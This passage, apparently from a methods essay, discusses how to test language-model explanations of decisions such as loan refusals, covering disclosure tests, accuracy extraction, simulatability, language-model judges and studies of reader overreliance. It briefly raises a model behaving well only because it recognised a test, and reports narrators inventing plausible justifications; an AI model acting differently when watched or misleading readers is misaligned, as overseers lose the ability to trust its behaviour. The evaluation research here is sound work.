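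For songs, the judge scored the templates 1.01 for transparency and the newsletter critic 3.40, although the templates were closer to the real reason. The judge saw the user's profile, the item and the explanation, but apparently not how the recommender worked, so it couldn't tell which explanation was true. Oshchepkov and Tommasel also graded persuasiveness, satisfaction and accuracy (consistency with the user's known preferences). None of these criteria would reward a statement that the recommendation was uncertain, that another explanation fitted, or that a different listening history would have changed it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared explanations from three prompt configurations with explanations written by experts. Its criteria were accuracy, completeness and readability, which don't score the three disclosures separately either.

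Besides the warning, software could use a template to fill in the count of retrained versions and the list of tested changes. A template can't reverse a direction or add a made-up number. The language model would then write only the alternatives and the summary, which require relating several results to each other.

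## Testing whether the prompt works

The reply shown for the revised loan prompt was an illustration. To find out how a real narrator responds, a bank has to check whether each disclosure is in the letter, whether it is true, and whether it appears in the cases that call for it. For example, the narrator might write that one of five retrained versions would have approved the loan when two would have, or it might give every applicant the same warning, whether or not it applies.

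### Why counting mentions misleads

Suppose the bank tries two prompts on 200 refused applications. For 100 of them, the retrained versions of the model produce different decisions, so the refusal is fragile. For the other 100, all versions produce the same decision.

| | Warnings in 100 fragile cases | Warnings in 100 stable cases | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 80 | 70 | 0.10 |
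| Prompt 2 | 60 | 10 | 0.50 |

Prompt 1 produces more warnings than prompt 2, 150 against 70, but it produces them nearly as often for applicants with stable refusals as for those with fragile ones. The warning rate for fragile refusals minus the rate for stable ones measures how well the warnings distinguish the two groups. This difference is zero if the narrator always warns or never warns.

Fragile cases are probably rarer in practice than in this test. If 100 of every 1,000 refusals are fragile, prompt 1 produces 80 justified warnings and 630 unjustified ones, so 11% of its warnings are justified. Prompt 2 produces 60 justified warnings and 90 unjustified ones, so 40% are justified.

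Prompt 2 also misses 40% of the fragile cases, twice as many as prompt 1. A bank that sends every flagged refusal to a human reviewer might accept 710 reviews instead of 150 to miss fewer fragile cases. The difference in rates gives both kinds of error equal weight, so the bank should report the two rates as well.

### Test cases with known answers

These scores require cases where the tester knows in advance what a good letter would contain. Each disclosure needs both cases that call for it and controls that don't:

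| Disclosure | Cases that call for it | Controls | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Retrained versions disagree, or the input is out-of-distribution | All versions agree on an ordinary input | Warning rate in the cases minus warning rate in the controls |
| Alternatives | Two attribution methods conflict | The two methods agree | Rate of correctly described conflicts in the cases minus rate of reported conflicts in the controls |
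| Flips | At least one single change flips the decision | No single change does | Share of letters that give a valid flip and no invalid one, or correctly state that no single change works |

Some controls should have scores near the limit, like the applicant who scored between 0.54 and 0.56 in every retrained version. Out-of-distribution cases are easy to make by altering ordinary inputs, as Lukassen and colleagues did with the energy records.

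To test how a narrator handles conflicting attributions, the tester can build a conflict into the model. SHAP and removal disagree on the loan formula with its joint term but agree on the simpler formula with the same Shapley values, 0.22 + 0.20A + 0.15B + 0.15C. A narrator that reports a conflict under both formulas isn't using the data. The flip controls are just as simple to make, for example by setting the bank's limit to 0.40, where no single change would get this applicant approved.

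Leaving out borderline cases makes the results clearer. *Would this change your answer?* sampled 30 responses to a prompt, edited the prompt and sampled again. Renaming the parameters, for example, cut Gemma's coding error from 26 of 30 responses to one. The paper counted the claim that an edit changes a behaviour as true if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15, and dropped the cases in between.

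Their false claims were edits that an investigating agent had thought worth testing, so nobody could reject them simply because they sounded unlikely. A bank could similarly retrain 50 versions of its loan model, call a refusal fragile if at least ten of them would approve the loan and stable if at most one would, and leave out refusals that fall in between. The test cases would then be more clear-cut than those in real use, many of which are borderline.

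### Crossing the instruction with the data

The revised loan prompt asks for more than the plain one and also supplies more data, so if its letters are better, the bank can't tell which change helped. An experiment can separate the two changes by using four prompts, which pair the plain or revised instruction with a smaller or larger set of data. The smaller set contains the score, the limit and one attribution. The larger set adds the scores from retrained versions, a second attribution and verified flips. Every test application goes through all four prompts, and the wording of each instruction stays the same whichever data accompany it.

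The invented scores below show four possible patterns. Each score is the warning rate in fragile cases minus the rate in stable ones.

| Cause of the omission | Plain, one attribution | Revised, one attribution | Plain, full data | Revised, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Missing request | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Both missing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
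| Something else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If adding the data raises the scores under both instructions, the narrator lacked relevant facts that it reports unprompted once it has them. If the revised instruction alone raises the scores, the narrator already had grounds for doubt but hadn't been prompted to state them. DeepSeek-R1's results on the altered energy forecasts suggest this second pattern for unusual inputs.

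If only the combination works, the request and the data depend on each other. The same calculation that revealed the joint term in the loan model measures this dependence. With D for the score under each prompt, it is

$$(D_{\text{revised, full}} - D_{\text{plain, full}}) - (D_{\text{revised, one}} - D_{\text{plain, one}})$$

For the third row this gives 0.45 - 0 = 0.45, and for the other rows it gives zero.

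When neither change helps, the narrator may be unable to interpret the data, or it may tend to leave doubt out. Asking it a direct question, such as how many of the five versions would have approved the loan, can distinguish the two. A narrator that answers correctly but still omits the fact from its letters can interpret the data, so the cause is more likely to be preference training or a tendency to produce a coherent story.

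Results will probably differ between disclosures. For flips, the revised instruction with only one attribution can produce either "not known" or a guess. An experimenter who only counted mentions would record the guesses as successes.

### Comparing a narrative with its data

Scoring hundreds of letters by hand is slow. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, automated the work with an extraction step, which Van den Bulck and colleagues later used for their accuracy figures. Their extractor, GPT-4o, sees the narrative and a list of the features, but not the SHAP values. Besides each feature's rank, direction and value, it returns any assumption about why the feature matters. Software then compares the first three with the table:

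$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{extracted entries that match the table}}{\text{all extracted entries}}$$

The software calculates accuracy separately for ranks, directions and values. If a narrative about four features swaps the second and third most important, two of the four ranks are wrong, so rank accuracy is 0.50, although a reader might see only one mistake.

To test the extractor, the researchers scrambled the SHAP values in 60 prompts before GPT-4o wrote the narratives. The extractor found a mismatch with the true table in all 60. They also ran it on 60 narratives written by members of their own team. It flagged eight, seven of which contained a mistake or an unclear statement. The researchers assumed that the other 52 were correct, so they could have missed errors in those narratives.

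In the main test, four language models each explained 60 predictions about football awards, credit risk and students' results. Their accuracy on direction was at least 0.96. Rank was harder, with Llama 3 70B scoring 0.82 to 0.83 over four runs and the human writers scoring 0.94 to 0.97. The human writers were slightly less accurate than the language models at copying values.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also compared a long instruction with a short one on the same data, which is half of the experiment described above. Across the four language models, the long instruction raised average rank accuracy from 0.73 to 0.88 and average direction accuracy from 0.87 to 0.98, but hardly changed value accuracy. Some of the gain may come from clearer narratives rather than fewer false ones, because the long instruction told the models to emphasise each feature's rank and direction, and the measure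 counts an unclear statement as an error.

The researchers then gave the narrators false tables, with the order of the features and the direction of every influence reversed. A narrator that copied such a table would almost never match the true directions. The researchers expected about 4% agreement with the true table and found 15% to 31%, depending on the model. In the student data, the narrators most often changed the direction for past class failures, apparently because the false table implied that failing helps. These changes happened to be right, but the same tendency would make a letter inaccurate if the model it described really did behave oddly. A tester can use reversed tables to detect this tendency before the narrator writes to any applicants.

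The assumptions can't be checked against the table, since it contains no reasons. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. It worked on isolated sentences. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", and when the researchers made 47 assumptions less reasonable by hand, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But it didn't consistently rise for assumptions that narrators wrote to justify the false tables, and for two of the four models it fell, probably because the narrators worded these assumptions plausibly.

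This kind of accuracy score also doesn't count omissions. If a narrative gives no value for a feature, the software leaves that feature out of the calculation, so a letter that gives only one value scores 1 if that value is correct. To test the three disclosures, the extractor needs extra fields, such as the number of versions that would have approved the loan, the factors described as working together, and each proposed change with its claimed result. Software should count an empty field as an omission, then check the filled fields against the data and the test case's label.

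### Predicting the model from its explanation

A letter can match its data and still leave a reader unable to predict what the model would do with a different application. Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps someone make such predictions. To measure it, a predictor, who can be a person or a language model, guesses the explained model's output on changed inputs without and with the explanation, as in Mayne and colleagues' *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The gain is the rise in accuracy:

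$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

Mayne and colleagues divide the gain in accuracy from the explanation by 1 minus the accuracy without it, which is the largest gain possible. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.76, the explanation has removed 20% of the errors. This makes results on easy and hard sets of questions more comparable.

The gain can also be negative. Without an explanation, someone who assumes that any single change would get the loan approved is right about two of the three changes. Someone who subtracts each Shapley value from the score predicts 0.52, 0.57 and 0.57, all refusals, and is right only about the debt. The revised letter states the result of all three changes, so asking about those changes would only test whether someone had read the letter. A fair test uses changed inputs that the letter doesn't list, which requires a model with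 more than three features.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 students, using yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. For example, GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling lane. The participants had to predict what it would answer if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. GPT-4's explanation mentioned that Oscars are awards and could get damaged, which doesn't settle the follow-up question.

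The researchers used seven methods to create the follow-up questions, such as replacing a word, adding a fact or changing "all" to "some". Participants first predicted GPT-4's answers without its explanations, then with them.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Questions with an added fact | 76% | 82% |
| Questions with a reversed condition, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
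| Questions written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The overall gain was about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose by more than a point, but part of that rise may come from seeing each question a second time, because the explanations always came in the second phase.

The participants' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. For a loan letter, such a rule would be that a new job and a long repayment term count heavily only in combination. Explanations misled participants when they included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and this led them to predict GPT-4's answer to a question about police officers incorrectly.

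### Explanations that belong to another model

An explanation can greatly improve someone's predictions of a model's answers without containing information about that model. For example, any sensible text about heart disease may help someone predict how a model will diagnose a similar patient. A mismatched-explanation control tests for this by giving the predictor an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer.

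Mayne and colleagues ran this control on five families of models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the prediction errors, and explanations from other families removed 31.7%. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the five families, 88% to 95% of the gain remained when the explanations came from other families, so most of their usefulness was not specific to the model they described.

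Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar result in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Seeing Llama 3 8B's step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 percentage points when it predicted that model's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on which model produced the reasoning.

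They also compared several ways of presenting an explanation. The figures are gains in percentage points over 1,204 pairs of questions:

| What GPT-5 mini received | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top-ranked sentence in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
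| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top-ranked word in a fixed template | -0.3 | -1.1 | 0.6 |

The template that quoted the passage's most important sentence did far better than the language model's fluent rewriting. Narrators also rewrite attributions, so fluent wording may make their explanations worse too. But the language model had to fit its version into one concise sentence and may have dropped evidence that the template kept, so the experiment doesn't show that fluent wording itself is harmful.

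The loan letter allows a stricter control. The formula 0.22 + 0.20A + 0.30B also gives this applicant 0.72, but it leaves out the repayment term. The bank can have the narrator explain a refusal by a model that uses this formula, then show the resulting letter to a second group of readers. If they predict the real model's decisions as well as readers of the real letter do, the real letter conveys little about that model.

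*Would this change your answer?* found no evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves. The study trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. When both were trained on the same data about one model's behaviour, the other predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did. Mayne and colleagues did find evidence of special self-knowledge, but the advantage they measured was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Both results may be right, because the first study tested yes-or-no predictions by trained models and Mayne and colleagues mostly tested free-form explanations by much larger ones.

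### Language models as judges

Most of these tests use language models as predictors because testing with people is slow and expensive, but the results can be misleading. Hong and Roth's study gave the same task to students, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with two for the students.

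Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the students had to guess every time. In one condition, explanations raised GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%, mainly because it guessed more often. The share of questions on which it guessed rose from 76.8% to 91.9%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. On the questions that people also answered, the language-model judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

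The choice of predictor can reverse a result. In *Would this change your answer?*, models trained to explain their own behaviour wrote explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident counterfactuals that were often false. A bank should therefore use at least two predictors of different strength, require each to answer every question, and have people do a sample of the task.

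Language-model judges are even less reliable when they grade explanations directly, so a high rating doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. *XAI-Arena* (2026) compared language models' ratings of faithfulness with a measure of how the explained model's output changes as features are removed in order of importance. The correlation was only -0.127. The ratings correlated strongly with how stable an explanation was, although this may be partly because SHAP did better than LIME on both.

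In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a small Mistral model and people judge explanations of how software classified iris flowers. They concluded that language models could rate explanations on subjective scales but could not yet replace human judges. One statement on the scales was "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process". A language model's agreement with that statement is weak evidence that a loan applicant would trust the letter, and it is no evidence that the letter deserves trust.

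Language models are safer judges when the task is narrow. Extracting a letter's claim that one of five versions would have approved the loan takes only careful reading, and software can check the number. Whether the letter is "appropriately cautious" depends on how reliable the refusal is, so a model judging this should be given the case's label and a written rule for what counts as a warning.

### Repeated samples and paraphrased prompts

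Two prompts can get different scores by chance. For the difference in warning rates, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_f(1-p_f)}{n_f} + \frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n_s}}$$

where p is the warning rate, n is the number of applications, and f and s stand for fragile and stable. For prompt 1, this is about 0.06, so the 95% interval around its score of 0.10 runs from roughly -0.02 to 0.22. Even 200 applications can't establish that its warnings discriminate at all. The interval for prompt 2 runs from 0.39 to 0.61.

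This formula assumes one letter per application. Ten letters about the same application show how much the narrator varies, but they aren't ten independent tests, because they share the same data. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add applications than repeats. A few repeats are still necessary because results can vary even at a sampling temperature of zero. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues did four identical runs of Mistral Large at that setting, and its rank accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 0.87.

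For self-explanations, repeated sampling also shows the highest possible score. If a model's answers to the same question vary, no explanation can make its next answer fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who knew each model's most likely answer would remove 77.8% of the errors for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations removed about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

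The wording of an instruction is another source of chance variation. If the bank tests only one plain and one revised instruction, an incidental phrase in either could cause a difference in results. It can instead write five paraphrases of each and compare the two groups. The revised instruction works reliably only if the gap between the groups is large compared with the spread within them. Mayne and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they varied the prompts they gave the tested models. The bank should also choose its final wording on one set of applications and measure its performance on another, because the best of many paraphrases will have scored well partly by luck.

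### Faithfulness or consistency

A self-explanation that passes these tests fits the model's behaviour, but people disagree about whether that makes it faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that it does not. The usual tests edit an input and compare the model's outputs, so they measure whether the model is consistent with itself. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree, so Parcalabescu and Frank consider consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

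Parcalabescu and Frank also object to the individual tests. One test inserts a word that changes the model's answer, and counts the new explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the word. But the word may have shifted the model's attention to another part of the input, which the explanation correctly names. Another test introduces a mistake into the model's step-by-step reasoning, and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. But a model could fail this test just because it can answer the question without the reasoning. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely.

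Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation. If "fever" strongly affected the diagnosis of pneumonia but hardly affected the explanation, the score falls. This is closer to the model's processing than a comparison of outputs, but two texts can depend on the same words for different reasons, and they class CC-SHAP as a consistency measure too.

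Mayne and colleagues take the opposite view and treat simulatability as a direct test of faithfulness. *Would this change your answer?* avoids the dispute by treating an explanation as a claim about behaviour rather than internal computation.

The disagreement is partly about what the word means, and which definition matters depends on what the explanation is for. A doctor who wants to know whether the chatbot would change its diagnosis without the fever needs a correct prediction, whatever process produced it. The loan applicant does too, and the bank can check that prediction directly by running its model. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection matters more when someone asks about a motive, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. *Would this change your answer?* acknowledges that there may be no clean edit to the prompt that could settle such questions.

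## What the explanations do to their readers

Even a letter that describes the explained model correctly can lead its reader to a worse decision. Suppose a case worker at the bank reviews each refusal and can overturn it. An explanation helps if the case worker confirms more of the correct refusals and overturns more of the wrong ones. In most experiments on this question, readers see an explanation of a chatbot's answer and judge whether the answer is correct. In studies of narrated attributions, readers mostly give their opinion of the text.

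### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Someone who accepts wrong outputs overrelies on the model, and someone who rejects right ones underrelies on it. Average agreement can't distinguish the two. In this invented example, case workers review 100 refusals, half of them wrong, with one of three styles of letter:

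| Style of letter | Right refusals confirmed | Wrong refusals confirmed | All refusals confirmed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Informative | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Persuasive | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100 | 50 |

The vague and informative letters produce the same level of agreement, but the informative one leads to 30 more correct decisions. The persuasive letter produces complete agreement but no more correct decisions than the vague one. Trust ratings have the same weakness as agreement, because a reader can trust a model more without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

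Experimenters therefore need two rates: the share of right outputs that people accept, a_R, and the share of wrong outputs that they accept, a_W. The difference between them measures how well people tell right from wrong. If a share q of the outputs is right, the share of correct decisions is

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

When nearly all of a model's outputs are correct, a reader who accepts every one is nearly always right, and any explanation will seem to work. Many experiments therefore make half of the outputs wrong. This makes overreliance easy to measure, but it also makes caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate model.

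### Plain explanations, contradictions and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta's answers were right half the time. Participants saw each answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, each of which argued for Theta's answer.

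| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of the accuracy on right and wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

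An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the answer had no sources, adding an explanation also reduced the share of people who said they would ask a follow-up question, from 71.4% to 28.2% for right answers and from 65.3% to 27.6% for wrong ones. A plain explanation can therefore discourage the questions that would expose a mistake.

Sources without an explanation increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When people did click, they gave the correct answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

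Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil put the country's share of the continent's population at more than two thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The researchers didn't vary the contradictions experimentally, so some of the gap may come from differences between the questions. But 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its explanation was contradictory.

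Kim and colleagues report that Si and colleagues (2024) had reached similar conclusions about explanations and inconsistencies in a smaller fact-checking study, with 16 people per condition. Both results suggest that having a language model polish an explanation for coherence is risky, because removing a contradiction without fixing the underlying error takes away a clue that could help readers notice the error.

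A contradiction is still an unreliable warning, because readers may not notice it. They could check the Brazilian figures with simple division, but few loan applicants could spot a conflict between two attribution methods in a paragraph of prose. A letter that stated the conflict would warn applicants who could not spot it themselves.

### More persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how an explanation's tone affects people's decisions. Each of the 320 participants predicted either whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. For every case, they saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also read an explanation by GPT-4o, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style depending on the group.

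No style of explanation significantly changed how often people were right, but the explanations did affect how often people followed the model's prediction. Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase. Extremely persuasive ones had a weaker effect, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language suspicious.

Follow-up analyses suggest why more agreement didn't lead to more accuracy. People without an explanation followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. People with an explanation followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions. The researchers had not planned these analyses, which are therefore weaker evidence than the main result.

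This experiment is closer to the loan case than Theta's trivia questions are, because it used tables of data about people. However, GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, and its explanations were not based on SHAP values. It was also not asked for uncertainty, alternative explanations or counterfactuals in any of the three styles. The results show what to expect from a plain prompt, and that a neutral tone doesn't prevent overreliance.

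### Arguments for and against an answer

A dual explanation gives readers reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to accept it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested such explanations on high school graduates, most of whom could follow an argument but not solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

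The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a dual explanation. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided and dual explanations using only the problem and the answer.

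| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |

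The last column uses figures from the paper's appendix, which match the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different accuracies for some groups.

Palod and colleagues found that people who read dual explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers. People who read summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Those who read full reasoning traces told right answers from wrong ones as well as readers of dual explanations did, with the same overall accuracy. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that only dual explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

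They also describe reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative. A purely persuasive text would increase acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. The one-sided explanations increased acceptance by 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 points for wrong ones, so they may have contained some useful information.

They also claim that these two formats increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer. It was 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 41.9% with reasoning traces and 40.9% with dual explanations. Someone who accepted answers at random would have scored about 50%.

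All these differences are uncertain, because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people. The appendix compares dual explanations with the other four formats on accuracy, acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong answers, and only two of the twelve tests were significant. Dual explanations led to higher accuracy than the answer alone (p = 0.032) and to fewer accepted wrong answers than one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). Readers accepted 46.9% of wrong answers with dual explanations and 54.2% with the answer alone, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.156). Dual explanations did not differ significantly from summaries on any of the three measures.

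Even the evidence for a gain in accuracy depends on the method of analysis. The p-value of 0.032 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. A simple comparison of the two percentages in the same appendix gives a gain of 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from -2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The results are encouraging for dual explanations, particularly as a replacement for one-sided ones, but the experiment needs to be repeated on a larger scale.

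The content of the dual explanations may also have limited their effect. In one example printed in the paper, DeepSeek-R1 had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists mistakes that someone could make but DeepSeek-R1 had not, such as a sign error that would lead to a different answer option. The prompt required reasons why each answer might be wrong and did not allow DeepSeek-V3 to report that there were none, so it had to invent doubts about correct answers.

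Dual explanations address whether an answer is correct, so these results can't show how readers would use a loan letter that gives competing accounts of what caused the score.

The effect of dual explanations also seemed to depend on prior knowledge. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, 80.0% of judgments were correct when they saw only DeepSeek-R1's answer and 61.5% when they saw a dual explanation. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, 46.7% were correct with only the answer and 56.7% with a dual explanation. Arguments on both sides may confuse people who already know the answer and help those who don't, but the group who knew the answer immediately was very small.

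### Uncertainty shown on words, steps or whole answers

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. In the study, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could also open links or search the web.

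One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single percentage that GPT-4o mini itself had stated for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with individual words shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

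| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

In the researchers' statistical models, shading words to show uncertainty significantly increased agreement with the language model, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. The other two displays did not significantly change agreement, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Shading may have increased agreement because readers took the unshaded words as confirmed, but the study didn't test this.

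The percentages on each argument led people to search the web less often, for 24.7% of the questions compared with 34.2% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and to open fewer links. They also targeted their searches better, searching for 33.9% of the questions the language model got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. Their confidence in their final answers fell from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5. They evidently paid attention to the percentages, although they didn't get more answers right.

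The experiment doesn't establish that accurate information about uncertainty is useless, because Villavicencio and colleagues did not select the uncertainty scores for quality. They wanted to reproduce current practice, and they note that language models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. If a wrong answer comes with a low uncertainty score, a reader who follows the score will be more likely to accept the answer. The three displays also differed in their measurements and graphics as well as in their level of detail.

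Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which people made better decisions when a predictive model's output came with a measure of its uncertainty. But Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust without making their decisions more accurate. Even when scores are calibrated, readers need other evidence to tell which of several equally confident predictions are wrong.

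The exact wording may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement that uncertainty exists had less effect. A narrator that writes "the data are subject to some uncertainty" may therefore meet the prompt's requirement without making readers more careful.

Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and its uncertainty score. Six of the classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with these wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers concluded that scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. But they had chosen the images so that half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, which would mislead anyone who trusted the scores. They also had no group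 without scores, so the study can't show whether the scores made the experts more or less likely to agree.

The experts then saw an explanation of which parts of the image had made the model uncertain. This tended to raise their confidence in correct classifications and lower it in wrong ones with high uncertainty, but the results were mixed for wrong ones with low uncertainty. In four cases, the expert became more confident in a wrong answer because the highlighted parts matched their own doubts. An explanation of uncertainty can therefore persuade experts by making the model appear to think as they do.

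None of these experiments tested a measured count such as "one of five retrained versions would have approved this loan". Such a count avoids the problem of invented percentages, but it is unclear whether case workers would use it to overturn the right refusals.

### Narrated attributions and flips

Studies of narrated attributions have mostly measured readers' opinions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people looked at charts from SHAP, LIME and other explanation methods in seven decision scenarios, with and without text about the charts written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding of the model by 0.35 points and of their trust in it by 0.26. The paper also reports that people with the least experience of such charts gained most.

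These gains would be beneficial if the models in the scenarios deserved more trust. The researchers measured perceived understanding and trust, time on the page and perceived helpfulness, but not whether people accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones. The results are therefore equally consistent with explanations that improved readers' judgment and explanations that only persuaded them.

Readers can also be mistaken about whether they understand a model's reasoning. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, the highest rate for any format, but for only 56.5% of the actual reasoning traces. A different model had written the one-sided explanations after the fact, without seeing the reasoning.

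People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but the share they judged correctly was lower when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). People may have found traces unhelpful more often when the answer was wrong, which would explain part of these differences. Even if so, a high helpfulness rating is poor evidence that an explanation improved anyone's judgment.

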